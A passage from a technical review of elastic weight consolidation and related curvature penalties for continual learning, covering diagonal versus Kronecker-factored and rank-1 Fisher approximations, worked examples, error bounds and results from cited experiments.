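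Fading the old importances limits this growth. If every task contributes an importance of 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty's strength levels off at 9. A new task with curvature 1 then moves the parameter a tenth of the way to that task's minimum, however many tasks came before. The network can keep learning, but it gradually forgets its oldest tasks.

Schwarz and colleagues also try to keep the stiffness from interfering with new learning by using two networks. The first learns the new task without any penalty. The second, which stores the old skills, then learns to reproduce the first network's outputs while online EWC protects the parameters that matter for earlier tasks. The second network still has to fit every task into a fixed number of parameters.

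### How much each task leaves behind

Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, calculate the effect of a growing sum for a network that memorises random patterns. They adapt the analysis in the original EWC work. The network has M adjustable output weights W. Each task is one pattern, which produces a list of M random features x and has a correct output y. The features have a mean of zero and a mean square of 1/M, so each pattern adds 1/M to the importance of every weight. After t earlier patterns, the importance is t/M, and the network minimises

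½ (W x − y)² + ½ (t/M) ‖W − W_old‖²

Setting the slope to zero and treating the squared length of x as exactly 1 gives

W = W_old (I − x xᵀ / (1 + t/M)) + y xᵀ / (1 + t/M)

(The printed version has an extra y in the first term.) The first term is what remains of the old weights, and the second is the new information. The network therefore learns a share 1/(1 + t/M), or M/(M + t), of the new pattern, where t is the number of patterns and M is the number of weights. This share is close to 1 while t is much smaller than M, one half when t equals M, and roughly M/t when t is much larger than M. Raghunathan and colleagues describe the decline as proportional to 1/t, but that is accurate only in the last case.

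The same formula gives the amount retained. Averaged over random patterns, learning pattern t multiplies what is left of any earlier one by (M + t − 1)/(M + t). A pattern learned after k others starts with a share M/(M + k), and multiplying the later factors together leaves M/(M + t). The k cancels out, so on average every pattern has the same strength at the end, whether it came first or last. Without a penalty, the network learns each new pattern completely, but each one removes a fraction 1/M of what is left of the earlier ones. For 100 weights, the shares are:

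| Patterns before the latest | EWC: every pattern | No penalty: first pattern | No penalty: latest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 37% | 100% |
| 500 | 17% | 0.7% | 100% |

Once there are more patterns than the network can store, EWC spreads the loss evenly across them, so every pattern is weak and interference from the others can mask it. Plain gradient descent loses old patterns as it learns new ones, but it still recalls the most recent few. This helps explain why Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that EWC did worse than plain gradient descent in this situation.

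Raghunathan and colleagues propose adding units when a layer has no spare capacity. The new units start with an importance of zero, so they can learn freely. They prove that, in the pattern problem, the new units' output weights learn the new task while the old weights stay unchanged. The network's answers to old inputs can still change, because the new units also respond to those inputs.

### Measurements on longer sequences

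The experiments in *NORACL* used small networks with one output layer for all tasks and no information about which task an image came from. The penalty was online EWC with a moving average, at α = 0.9. These are the average accuracies after the last task for networks with two hidden layers:

| Network | Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | Rotated MNIST, 5 tasks | Split MNIST, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 12,900 parameters | 41.9% | 56.1% | 72.1% |
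| Fixed, 26,400 parameters | 56.5% | 63.3% | 71.2% |
| Fixed, 54,900 parameters | 73.3% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| Growing | 79.4% (49,200 parameters) | 74.9% (42,900) | 73.9% (23,300) |

Network size mattered most on permuted MNIST, where the tasks have little in common, and made almost no difference on Split MNIST. Increasing the fixed network from 82,000 to 1.5 million parameters on Split CIFAR-10, with features from a frozen image network, changed accuracy only from 85.0% to 84.7%. Limited capacity is therefore a problem mainly for long sequences of dissimilar tasks.

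Raghunathan and colleagues then extended permuted MNIST to 50 tasks and tracked how many parameters could still move. Their measure is

number of plastic parameters = Σ_i 1 / (1 + λF̃_i)

where F̃ is the moving average. A parameter with no importance counts as 1, and one with λF̃_i = 9 counts as a tenth. They call this fraction a relative learning rate, but the penalty's pull is zero at the start of a task, so it does not slow the first step. The fraction is better understood as how far the parameter gets towards its new best value if the new task's loss has a curvature of 1. With a curvature of 0.01 and λF̃_i = 1, the formula counts the parameter as half plastic, although it covers only 1% of the distance.

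The number of plastic parameters and the accuracy both fell fastest in a fixed network with two hidden layers of 32 units. A fixed network with layers of 75 and 32 units did better at first, but a network that started with 32 units per layer and grew to about the same size overtook it on both measures within roughly ten tasks and finished with the highest accuracy, about 48%. In a 100-task run, the growing network and the larger fixed one ended with similar numbers of plastic parameters, but the growing one was still more accurate, so that number does not fully explain the difference in accuracy.

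Some of the early stiffening occurs because the moving average starts at zero. If the importances were the same for every task, the average would reach 10% of its final value after one task, 65% after ten and 99.5% after fifty. The penalty would grow over that period even if the network had nothing new to learn from the later tasks.

*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* tests two importance penalties, online EWC and SI, on language models that learn 100 sets of 50 or 100 question-answer pairs in turn. After the last set, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning could answer 1.2% of all the questions, averaged over three datasets. No single method of reducing forgetting got above 8.1%. The best combination reached 34.9%. It used an importance penalty, generated examples of old material, training to match the previous model's predictions, and a separate small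 update for each task that was then merged into the main weights. The generated examples and the merging gave the largest average gains.

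## How accurate the diagonal is in deep networks

Suppose task A's loss has this Hessian for two of a network's parameters:

H = [[2, 1.8], [1.8, 2]]

A linear unit with squared error has this Hessian if each of its two inputs has a mean square of 2 and their product averages 1.8. Such inputs usually rise and fall together, as neighbouring pixels do. Changing the parameters by δ from the minimum raises A's loss by

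½ (2δ₁² + 2δ₂² + 3.6 δ₁δ₂)

The change (1, −1) raises task A's loss by 0.2, and the change (1, 1) raises it by 3.8. As with the tilted bowl in the first section, the diagonal approximation gives the same increase for both, here 2. A diagonal penalty therefore protects task A too strongly against the first change, by a factor of ten, and too weakly against the second.

With n parameters, the diagonal can underestimate the increase in loss by at most a factor of n, a limit it reaches when all the parameters are perfectly correlated and change together. But it can overestimate the increase by any factor, because some combinations of changes may leave the loss the same even though every diagonal entry is positive.

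The diagonal forecast would be right on average if the parameter changes had independent random signs, because the interaction terms would average to zero. But training on task B doesn't change parameters at random. In a linear unit, the gradient for each example is the output error times the inputs, so weights with similar inputs tend to move together. If B's inputs are correlated in the same way as A's, gradient descent tends to move the weights in the direction where the diagonal underestimates the increase in A's loss.

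### When the other parameters can readjust

A diagonal entry measures curvature with the other parameters held fixed, but changing a parameter raises the loss less if the others can readjust. In the example, raising θ₁ by 1 raises the loss by 1 if θ₂ stays fixed, but by only 0.19 if θ₂ falls by 0.9, the adjustment that minimizes the increase. The curvature in θ₁ after readjustment is 0.38, which equals 1/(H⁻¹)₁₁. In general, 1/(H⁻¹)_ii is never larger than H_ii, and the two are equal only if parameter i doesn't interact with any other.

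Hassibi and Stork use the readjusted curvature in their pruning method, Optimal Brain Surgeon. The forecast rise in loss from deleting weight k is

θ_k² / (2 (H⁻¹)_kk)

Optimal Brain Surgeon also adjusts the remaining weights by the amounts needed for the predicted rise to hold. If θ₁ is 1 in the example, Optimal Brain Damage, which uses only the diagonal, predicts that deleting θ₁ will raise the loss by 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon predicts a rise of 0.19 and increases θ₂ by 0.9.

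In the Laplace approximation, the variance of θ₁ is 1/H₁₁ = 0.5 if we know θ₂ exactly and (H⁻¹)₁₁ = 2.63 if we don't. EWC uses the first variance, so it treats each parameter as more certain than it is when the others are unknown.

It might seem better to use the readjusted curvature as the importance, but the result is worse for some changes:

| Change in (θ₁, θ₂) | True cost | Forecast from H_ii | Forecast from 1/(H⁻¹)_ii |
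|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| (1, −0.9) | 0.19 | 1.81 | 0.34 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.38 |
| (1, 1) | 3.8 | 2 | 0.38 |

The readjusted curvature is nearly right when θ₂ compensates for θ₁, but ten times too low when both rise together. A pruning program can make the compensating change, whereas a diagonal penalty pulls θ₂ back toward its old value regardless of how θ₁ has changed. Computing the readjusted curvature also requires the full Hessian.

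### The choice of coordinates

The Hessian's diagonal depends on the coordinates we use for the parameters. If we replace θ₁ and θ₂ with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the loss surface stays the same, but the Hessian now has 3.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the diagonal forecast is exact. Every Hessian is diagonal in some set of coordinates, but finding them requires decomposing the whole matrix.

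*Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (2025) separates an optimiser's choice of coordinates from its choice of power by writing the matrix that rescales the gradient as U Dᵖ Uᵀ. U sets the coordinates, D contains one number for each coordinate, and p is the power. The same separation is useful for penalties. EWC uses the network's own weights as coordinates, with p = 1. The square-root importances that Benzing tested change p to ½ but keep the same coordinates, so they still ignore interactions between weights.

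The network's own weights are often a poor choice of coordinates. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) uses Fisher values to score the parts of a model update, and warns that scoring each weight separately ignores interactions between tightly coupled weights, such as those in the same weight matrix. Its alternative is to take the coordinates from a Kronecker-factored approximation, but these still miss interactions between blocks.

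### How much of the Fisher matrix is off the diagonal

de Haan and colleagues measured the diagonal's share directly, in their network of roughly 55,000 parameters trained on Split MNIST. They computed the full Fisher matrix F and compared it with its diagonal D using a normalised inner product. This multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the sizes of both matrices (again the square root of the sum of squared entries). The result was about 0.09.

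D equals F on the diagonal and is zero elsewhere, so their inner product before normalisation is the sum of D's squared entries. The normalised value is therefore the Frobenius norm of D divided by that of F. Its square is the diagonal's share of the sum of F's squared entries. For a value of 0.09, that share is 0.0081, or less than 1%.

The off-diagonal entries dominate because there are so many of them, not because they are individually large. Only one entry in 55,000 is on the diagonal, so the diagonal's 0.8% of the total is about 450 times its proportional share. A typical diagonal entry (in the root-mean-square sense) is about 21 times as large as a typical entry of the whole matrix.

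For the identity matrix, which penalises every parameter equally, the same normalised inner product was about 0.01. Together, the two values imply that importance is very uneven, roughly as if 1% of the parameters shared all of it equally. The identity's value also implies that the curvature is about as concentrated as if it lay in five or six equally steep directions, but with rounding it could be anywhere from one to twelve.

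Forgetting depends on which way task B moves the parameters, so it can't be predicted from the diagonal's share of the Hessian's sum of squared entries alone. Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters, and its old loss has a curvature of 100 in each of 100 directions and is flat in all the others. If these 100 directions are spread evenly over the parameters, every diagonal entry is 1 and the diagonal contains 1% of the sum of squares. When every parameter changes by the same amount with a random sign, the increase in the old loss estimated from the diagonal is typically within about 14% of the true increase. When the parameters move along one of the steep directions, the estimate is a hundred times too low. When they avoid all the steep directions, the old loss doesn't increase and the estimate is far too high.

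de Haan and colleagues also compared forgetting under different curvature matrices. They started every method from the same θ_A and adjusted training so that each reached 90% accuracy on task B after the same number of steps. Plain training raised A's loss the most, and EWC reduced the rise. Their own method, which stores only the diagonal but adjusts the activity of the units as they process each input, closely matched the rise under a penalty with the full Fisher matrix. So a stored diagonal does not have to limit a method to a diagonal penalty.

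The network had a single output layer for both tasks, and even with the full Fisher penalty, its combined loss on all the digits fell and then rose again. Training on new digits lowers the outputs for the old ones in a way that depends on the input, but a penalty on the parameters is the same for every input.

### Near-block-diagonal Hessians

Some of the off-diagonal entries may be close to zero because of how networks are built. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plotted the Hessian of a small network with 8 hidden units and 100 output classes. Within each layer, most of the large entries fell into square blocks along the diagonal, with one block for the weights entering each unit. They also cite reports of similar structure in the language models GPT-2 and OPT-125M.

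For a linear model with squared error, the Hessian is exactly block-diagonal, with one block for each row of the weight matrix, because each output depends only on its own row. Softmax with cross-entropy makes the rows interact. As shown earlier, the second derivatives with respect to the logits are p_i(1 − p_i) within a class and −p_i p_j between two classes. In an untrained network with C classes, every probability is about 1/C, so the blocks between classes are about 1/(C − 1) the size of those on the diagonal, which is 11% for ten classes and 0.003% for a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

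Hidden units interact through the outputs they share. Their outgoing weights start out independent, so the products of those weights tend to cancel when summed over many outputs. Dong and colleagues prove that the interaction between any two hidden units becomes small relative to the units' own Hessian blocks as the number of outputs, C, grows. The proof covers random networks with one hidden layer and random Gaussian inputs.

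That result is less helpful for the benchmarks in this field, which have few classes. With squared error, plenty of data and C classes, the limiting formula implies that the block between two hidden units has a squared size about 1/(4C) times that of a diagonal block. But a layer with m units has m − 1 such blocks for each diagonal one. With 400 hidden units and ten classes, the squared sizes of the off-diagonal blocks add up to about ten times the total for the diagonal blocks. With 16,000 units and 128,000 tokens, they add up to about 3% of that total. The Hessians of large language models may therefore be much closer to block-diagonal than those of the networks in which researchers usually test EWC.

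*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026) extends the measurements to transformers. In most parts of a transformer, each block again corresponds to one row of a weight matrix, but in the query and key matrices it corresponds to a whole attention head, because the heads work in parallel. The interactions between layers are visible at the start of training but fade by the end, when EWC computes its importances.

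Zhang explains why the interactions between layers fade by showing that they are proportional to the remaining excess loss. This explanation is incomplete because, with cross-entropy, the diagonal blocks also shrink as a network becomes confident. Showing that the interactions become relatively small requires comparing them with the diagonal blocks, as in the plots.

Experiments with optimisers also suggest that interactions between layers matter less than those within them. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025), a Gauss-Newton method that treated each layer separately needed 1.4 times as many steps as the full method to train a language model with 150 million parameters. SOAP, a strong existing optimiser, needed 3.4 times as many steps as the layerwise method. In *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026), keeping the terms between blocks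 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.52 percentage points, and accuracy improved in all five runs. These results concern the speed and quality of training, so they are only indirect evidence about forgetting.

A block-diagonal Hessian can still have large off-diagonal entries within its blocks. The entry for two weights in a block is proportional to the average product of their inputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, so these products don't cancel even if the units are independent. If a unit has 400 independent inputs, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the average square of an input is 2 and the average product of two different inputs is 1. The diagonal then contains only 1% of the sum of the block's squared entries.

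Zhang's optimiser Adam-mini replaces Adam's separate learning rate for each weight with one per block. This removes at least 99.9% of the values in Adam's running average v, with no loss of performance. Differences within a block therefore seem to matter little for training speed, but they could still matter for a penalty, where an error changes the final solution.

### Adding noise to a trained agent

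Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the Fisher diagonal by adding random noise to the weights of an agent that had learned a single Atari game. They measured its score over ten full games for each noise level, drawing new noise at every time step. They compared three kinds of noise:

| Noise | Variance for weight i | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The same for every weight | Most harmful |
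| Shaped by the inverse Fisher diagonal | Proportional to 1/(F_i + λ) | Less harmful |
| Only in weights with F_i = 0 | The same for each of these weights, zero for the rest | As harmful as the shaped noise |

Here λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The pattern was the same for every game the agent had learned. The advantage of the shaped noise shows that the diagonal contains information about which weights matter. But noise in weights with zero importance should have done no harm.

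The missing off-diagonal entries cannot explain this harm. In any positive semi-definite matrix, each entry satisfies

|F_ij| ≤ √(F_ii F_jj)

If a diagonal entry F_ii of the Fisher matrix is zero, every other entry in its row and column is zero too. F_ii is an average of squared slopes, so it can be zero only if the slope is zero for every input and every label to which the model assigns nonzero probability. The other entries in that row and column are averages of products that include this slope, so they are also zero.

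Interactions between weights should make little difference in this test, even if the off-diagonal entries are close to zero rather than exactly zero. The noise in different weights is independent, so the interaction terms average to zero in the quadratic forecast. The test therefore checks the diagonal values but gives little evidence about what a diagonal penalty misses when training moves many weights together.

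One possible explanation is that some of the zeros were sampling errors. If each of the 100 batches used for the Atari estimates contained 32 experiences, as in training, the sample had only 3,200 experiences. A ReLU unit that is active in one situation out of 10,000 has a 73% chance of never being active in a sample of this size. All the weights into and out of that unit would then get an importance of zero, although some might be essential in the rare situations that activate it.

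The noise may also have been too large for a local approximation. Suppose a ReLU unit receives a total input of −0.1 in every situation. Its output is always zero, and small changes to its incoming weights have no effect, so their true Fisher entries are zero. If noise in the total input has a standard deviation of 0.05, it switches the unit on only 2% of the time, but with a standard deviation of 0.3 it does so 37% of the time. The damage can be worse in a game, because one bad move may lead to situations the agent has rarely seen.

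The test doesn't separate these explanations, but a more detailed version could. If sampling is the cause, estimating the Fisher diagonal from more data should remove many of the false zeros. If the steps are too large, the harm should disappear quickly as the noise shrinks, even if the estimates stay the same.

The second and third kinds of noise may be equally harmful because they mainly disturb the same weights. Shaped noise is strongest in the weights with the smallest Fisher entries, so this would happen if most entries are close to zero. Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that their method underestimates the uncertainty of the parameters, but it seems to overestimate it, because in the Laplace approximation an importance that is too low gives a variance that is too high.

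### Keeping the interactions within each layer

To see how the Kronecker-factored approximation compresses the interactions within a layer, take one layer with inputs a and weights W, and let S be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the total inputs of its units. For a single example, the second derivative with respect to two weights is

∂²ℓ / ∂W_ij ∂W_kl = S_ik a_j a_l

Here W_ij is the weight from input j to unit i. This formula is exact, and it shows that the layer's whole block is the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, Q ⊗ S, where Q contains the products of the inputs.

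An average of such products over many examples is generally not a Kronecker product, so the approximation averages Q and S separately and multiplies the averages. Salari (2021), in *Kronecker-factored Hessian Approximation for Continual Learning*, describes this step and the assumption that layers do not interact. Averaging Q and S separately is exact if the inputs are unrelated to the curvature at the units.

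If a weight's squared input and curvature are related across examples, even the diagonal entries of the Kronecker-factored approximation can be wrong. Suppose a weight has a squared input of 1 and a curvature of 4 on one example, and a squared input of 9 and a curvature of 0 on another. The correct average of their product is 2, but multiplying the separate averages gives 5 × 2 = 10. The ordinary Fisher diagonal does not have this error. The Kronecker-factored approximation therefore captures interactions within a layer but loses some accuracy on the diagonal. For the unit in the opening example, whose curvature S is always 1, it recovers the full Hessian exactly.

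The storage is manageable. A layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs has 160,000 weights, so its full block has 25.6 billion entries. The two factors have 320,000 entries together, only twice as many as the diagonal. The penalty for a change ΔW in the weights is

½ Σ_ij ΔW_ij (S ΔW Q)_ij

so a program never has to build the large matrix. (The corresponding formula in the paper by Ritter and colleagues transposes ΔW, which would only work for layers with equal numbers of inputs and outputs.)

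Kronecker factors are harder to store than a diagonal over a long sequence of tasks. Fisher diagonals from several tasks add up to another diagonal, but Kronecker products generally don't add up to a single Kronecker product, so a program must keep separate factors for every task or approximate again. Salari proposes using one approximation for all previous tasks, so that memory use no longer grows with the number of tasks.

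### Results with Kronecker-factored penalties

Ritter and colleagues compared Kronecker-factored and diagonal penalties on fifty permuted MNIST tasks, using a network with two hidden layers of only 100 units each. Average accuracy after all fifty tasks was over 90% with the Kronecker-factored penalty, almost as high as with joint training, and substantially lower with diagonal penalties. At all three penalty strengths they plotted, the Kronecker-factored version was more accurate than the diagonal one on the first task, on the latest task and on average. The diagonal version did not do equally well on the first and latest tasks at any strength.

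The advantage was small on an easier sequence, in which a network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9 with a single output layer. Earlier work had reported just over 50% accuracy for EWC on this problem. Ritter and colleagues got much better results with a stronger diagonal penalty, so the low accuracy reported earlier was partly due to poor tuning.

They also trained a convolutional network on five image datasets in turn, with a separate output layer for each. These are the accuracies at the end of the sequence:

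| Dataset, in training order | Synaptic Intelligence | Diagonal | Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 87.27% | 96.48% | 97.17% |
| notMNIST (letters) | 79.12% | 93.41% | 94.78% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 84.61% | 88.09% | 90.36% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 77.44% | 81.79% | 85.59% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 57.61% | 53.80% | 59.11% |
| Average | 77.21% | 82.71% | 85.40% |

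The original table labels these figures test errors in its heading but accuracies in its caption. They must be accuracies, because a 97% error rate on MNIST would be implausibly high.

The benefit of the Kronecker-factored penalty over the diagonal one grows steadily along the sequence, from 0.7 points on the first dataset to 5.3 on the last. The network with the diagonal penalty retained the early tasks fairly well but had trouble learning the later ones. This pattern is consistent with over-protection, in which a diagonal penalty strong enough to protect the steep combinations of weights also blocks changes to many harmless ones that later tasks could have used.

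The choice of curvature approximation also affected accuracy more than the choice of anchor in this experiment. With a separate anchor for each task, as in the original EWC, the diagonal reached an average accuracy of 82.96% and the Kronecker factors reached 85.32%.

The advantage does not carry over to every network, as the CIFAR results in the CSQN experiments showed.

### A single direction for diffusion models

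In some models, one direction may matter more than the entire diagonal. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, studied networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. They found that when an image is mostly noise, the gradients from different examples point along nearly the same line. The empirical Fisher matrix is then close to

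F ≈ c μ μᵀ

where μ is the average gradient and c is a number that sets the scale. A matrix of this form has rank 1, which means that it has curvature in only one direction. The penalty is

(λ/2) c (Σ_i μ_i δ_i)²

It stores one number per parameter for μ, as the diagonal does for the importances. In the opening example, a rank-1 approximation along (1, 1) would give the correct loss increase of 3.8 for that change, but 0 instead of 0.2 for (1, −1).

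To test the approximation, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model small enough for them to compute its full matrix. The largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, was usually ten to a hundred times as large as any other. They measured the relative error of each approximation, which is the size of its difference from the full matrix divided by the size of the full matrix. For the diagonal, this error was close to 1 at every noise level, about the same as for a matrix of zeros. This agrees with de Haan and colleagues' measurement of 0.09, which corresponds to a relative error of 0.996. The rank-1 approximation had a lower error at medium and high noise levels.

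The theoretical argument for the rank-1 structure is weaker than these measurements. One step of the proof replaces the matrix x xᵀ with the identity times the squared length of x, and the two are equal only if x is a single number. In addition, the average gradient is zero at an exact minimum, so it can give the direction only if training stops just before reaching it.

Wang and colleagues then trained larger models on sequences of image classes, with two classes per task on the small datasets and twenty tasks of fifty classes on a reduced version of ImageNet. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. Some runs added distillation, in which the new network learns to match the previous one on images that the previous one generated. The table gives the average FID after the last task,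 with forgetting (the average rise in a task's FID since the model learned it) in brackets:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 102.6 (93.7) | 104.0 (88.0) | 115.4 (72.5) | 265.9 (67.9) |
| Diagonal | 62.2 (51.1) | 99.9 (81.7) | 128.6 (74.4) | 86.1 (34.2) |
| Rank-1 | 65.2 (58.3) | 96.9 (82.1) | 120.0 (77.4) | 74.3 (41.3) |
| Distillation | 10.1 (2.3) | 19.1 (3.9) | 61.2 (16.6) | 69.0 (46.2) |
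| Distillation and diagonal | 14.3 (5.2) | 27.7 (9.1) | 72.6 (17.9) | 73.8 (25.8) |
| Distillation and rank-1 | 7.6 (0.6) | 15.4 (0.9) | 50.5 (7.4) | 48.5 (15.2) |

Without distillation, the rank-1 penalty did not reduce forgetting more than the diagonal penalty did on any dataset, although it approximates the Fisher matrix much better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solutions for different tasks were too far apart for either penalty to find a good compromise. With distillation to keep the solutions closer together, the rank-1 penalty gave the best results on all four datasets.

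The comparison with the diagonal is not entirely fair, because Wang and colleagues used a penalty strength of 15,000 throughout. Adding the diagonal penalty to distillation made the average FID worse on every dataset, but a well-tuned diagonal penalty should do at least as well as distillation alone, since its strength can be set to zero. The rank-1 penalty, however, beat distillation alone on every dataset, and by a wide margin on ImageNet.

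Using two to five directions instead of the single average gradient worsened FID on CIFAR-10 from 50.5 to between 55.6 and 60.4. More directions should in principle describe the curvature better, but Wang and colleagues had to estimate them with an iterative method that may not have converged. They calculated the single direction differently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of adding directions from the effect of the estimation method.

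The rank-1 structure also depends on the type of model. The steepest direction accounted for about 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues in diffusion models at high noise levels, but only about 50% in a variational autoencoder, another type of image generator.

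## How curvature error and distance from the old solution combine

Even an exact Hessian describes task A's loss only near θ_A, because the curvature changes as the parameters move. The error of a diagonal penalty therefore comes from both its approximation of the Hessian and the distance the parameters travel from θ_A. Yin and colleagues combine the two in one bound, which also gives a condition for a training step to be useful.

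### Deriving the bound

Let M be the penalty's matrix, H the true Hessian of A's loss at θ_A, and r the length of the change δ. If training on A has converged and λ = 1, the penalty estimates A's gradient at θ_A + δ as Mδ. The true gradient there is H̄δ, where H̄ is the Hessian averaged along the straight line from θ_A to the current parameters. The error in the gradient is

e = (M − H̄)δ = (M − H)δ + (H − H̄)δ

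Let ε be the size of the Hessian error M − H, meaning the most by which this matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. Then the first part is at most εr. For the second part, suppose the Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. No point on the line is further than r from θ_A, so H̄ differs from H by at most ρr, and

|e| ≤ εr + ρr²

This is slightly pessimistic because points on the line are on average r/2 from θ_A, so the second term could be halved. With several old tasks, each contributes its own pair of terms, with the distance measured from that task's solution.

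The two terms grow at different rates. Suppose ε = 1 and ρ = 10:

| Distance r | Hessian error, εr | Changing curvature, ρr² | Share of the bound that an exact Hessian removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The two terms are equal at distance r = ε/ρ. Below that distance, a more accurate matrix helps most. Well above it, even a perfect matrix leaves most of the bound in place, so only a shorter move can reduce it much.

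For a diagonal penalty, ε can be large. In the tilted bowl from the first section, leaving out the off-diagonal entries gives ε = 49.5, about half the steepest curvature.

The distance from an old solution also tends to grow over a long sequence. If each of 20 tasks moves the parameters by the same distance in an unrelated direction, the last solution is about 4.4 times that distance from the first. For the first task, the ε term is then about 4.4 times as large as it was after one move, and the ρ term is 19 times as large.

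### When a step lowers the true joint loss

Let p be the gradient of the penalised loss at the current parameters. The true joint gradient is p − e. A gradient step moves the parameters by −ηp, and if the joint loss has a curvature of at most μ in every direction, it changes that loss by at most

−η|p|(|p| − |e|) + ½μη²|p|²

If |p| is larger than |e|, a small enough step must lower the true loss. Yin and colleagues require |p| to be at least c times the error bound, for some c above 1. The step is then guaranteed to lower the true loss for learning rates below 2(1 − 1/c)/μ. This limit is 1/μ when c = 2, but only 0.18/μ when c = 1.1.

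At the start of training on B, δ and the error are both zero, so the first steps are safe. Near the end, p approaches zero but the error usually does not, so the condition fails before training converges. The loss may still fall after that, but it is no longer guaranteed to. Yin and colleagues conclude that lowering the learning rate as training proceeds helps.

They also give a one-parameter example in which the loss does rise. The parameter starts at 0 and can move up to 1. The true joint loss and its approximation are

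F = (θ − 1)² + (ρ/6)θ³

F̃ = (θ − 1)² − (ε/4)θ²

With ρ = 4 and ε = 1, the approximation decreases until θ = 1. The true loss falls from 1 to 0.30 at θ = 0.62, then rises to 0.67 at θ = 1. Between 0.62 and 1, the two gradients have opposite signs, so every step toward θ = 1 increases the true loss.

The example is artificial, because task B's loss is zero everywhere and A's loss still has a slope at the starting point. But the same thing can happen after A has converged. For θ above zero, let

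L_A = ½θ² + θ³, L_B = ½(θ − 2)²

A's minimum is at θ = 0, with a curvature of 1 there. These are the end points for different penalties:

| Training on B with | Final θ | True joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| No training (start) | 0 | 2.00 |
| No penalty | 2 | 10.00 |
| Half the correct curvature | 1.33 | 3.48 |
| The exact curvature at θ_A | 1 | 2.00 |
| A's true loss | 0.55 | 1.37 |

With the exact curvature, training ends with the same joint loss it started with, because the cubic term makes A's loss rise faster than the penalty. Multiplying the exact curvature by λ = 2.65 would make training end at the true minimum. This is another reason the best λ may exceed its theoretical value, although with many parameters a single λ can't correct the error in every direction.

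### Longer training and more data

Yin and colleagues also bound the average size of the true joint gradient over T steps with a constant learning rate:

α/√T + β + γ₁√T + γ₂T

The constant γ₁ is proportional to ε and γ₂ to ρ. The first term falls with longer training, while the last two rise because the parameters can move further from θ_A. If the losses are convex and the penalty never has negative curvature, the gap between the final joint loss and its minimum is at most α/T + β, with different constants, so longer training does not weaken the guarantee. However, β is zero only if the penalty reproduces the old loss exactly.

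More training data does not remove the approximation error either. In their bound for performance on new data, the terms due to limited data shrink as each task's dataset grows, but a term proportional to ρr³ remains, and doubling the distance r multiplies it by eight.

### The 2020 experiments

To test the theory, Yin and colleagues trained networks on 20 tasks in sequence and averaged the results over five runs. For permuted and rotated MNIST they used two hidden layers of 256 units. For Split CIFAR they divided CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five related classes and gave a small convolutional network a separate output layer for each group. They varied the number of epochs, or passes through the data, per task. These are average accuracies over all 20 tasks, in per cent:

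| Benchmark | Epochs | No protection | EWC | Synaptic Intelligence | Kronecker-factored | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 1 | 59.1 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 82.9 | 96.8 |
| Permuted MNIST | 32 | 52.6 | 56.9 | 78.2 | 96.0 | 96.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 32 | 46.6 | 62.4 | 58.3 | 81.9 | 97.2 |
| Split CIFAR | 16 | 43.2 | 41.3 | 43.2 | 54.2 | 62.6 |
| Split CIFAR | 32 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 59.9 | 62.6 |
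| Split CIFAR | 128 | 30.9 | 37.0 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 62.6 |

The Kronecker-factored penalty had the highest accuracy of the sequential methods in every comparison. It also took five times as much computing time as EWC on the MNIST benchmarks and ten times as much on Split CIFAR.

On Split CIFAR, EWC's accuracy rose to 44.0% at 32 epochs and fell to 37.0% at 128. Yin and colleagues say this exactly matches their bound for T steps. That claim is too strong, because an upper bound can rise while the true value falls. Unprotected training followed the same pattern, peaking at 43.2%, so the pattern doesn't depend on errors in a penalty. With the best number of epochs for each, EWC beat unprotected training by only 0.8 points, which is within the noise.

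### Why EWC did so badly

EWC's 56.9% on permuted MNIST is far below its accuracy in other studies. Benzing got 97.1% with EWC on ten permuted tasks, where even an equal penalty on every parameter reached 88%. Twenty tasks are harder than ten, but the Kronecker result shows that the network had enough capacity for all twenty.

The missing off-diagonal entries explain at most part of EWC's failure. Synaptic Intelligence also stores only one importance value per parameter, but it scored 78.2% in the same network, so more than half of the 39-point gap between EWC and the Kronecker-factored penalty comes from something else.

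Tuning is a likely cause. The chosen λ for EWC was 1 on permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR and 10 on rotated MNIST. Those values are close to what Bayes' rule suggests, but other experiments have needed values thousands of times larger, depending on the optimiser and how the program computes the importances. If the search stopped near 10, the penalty may have been too weak to have much effect.

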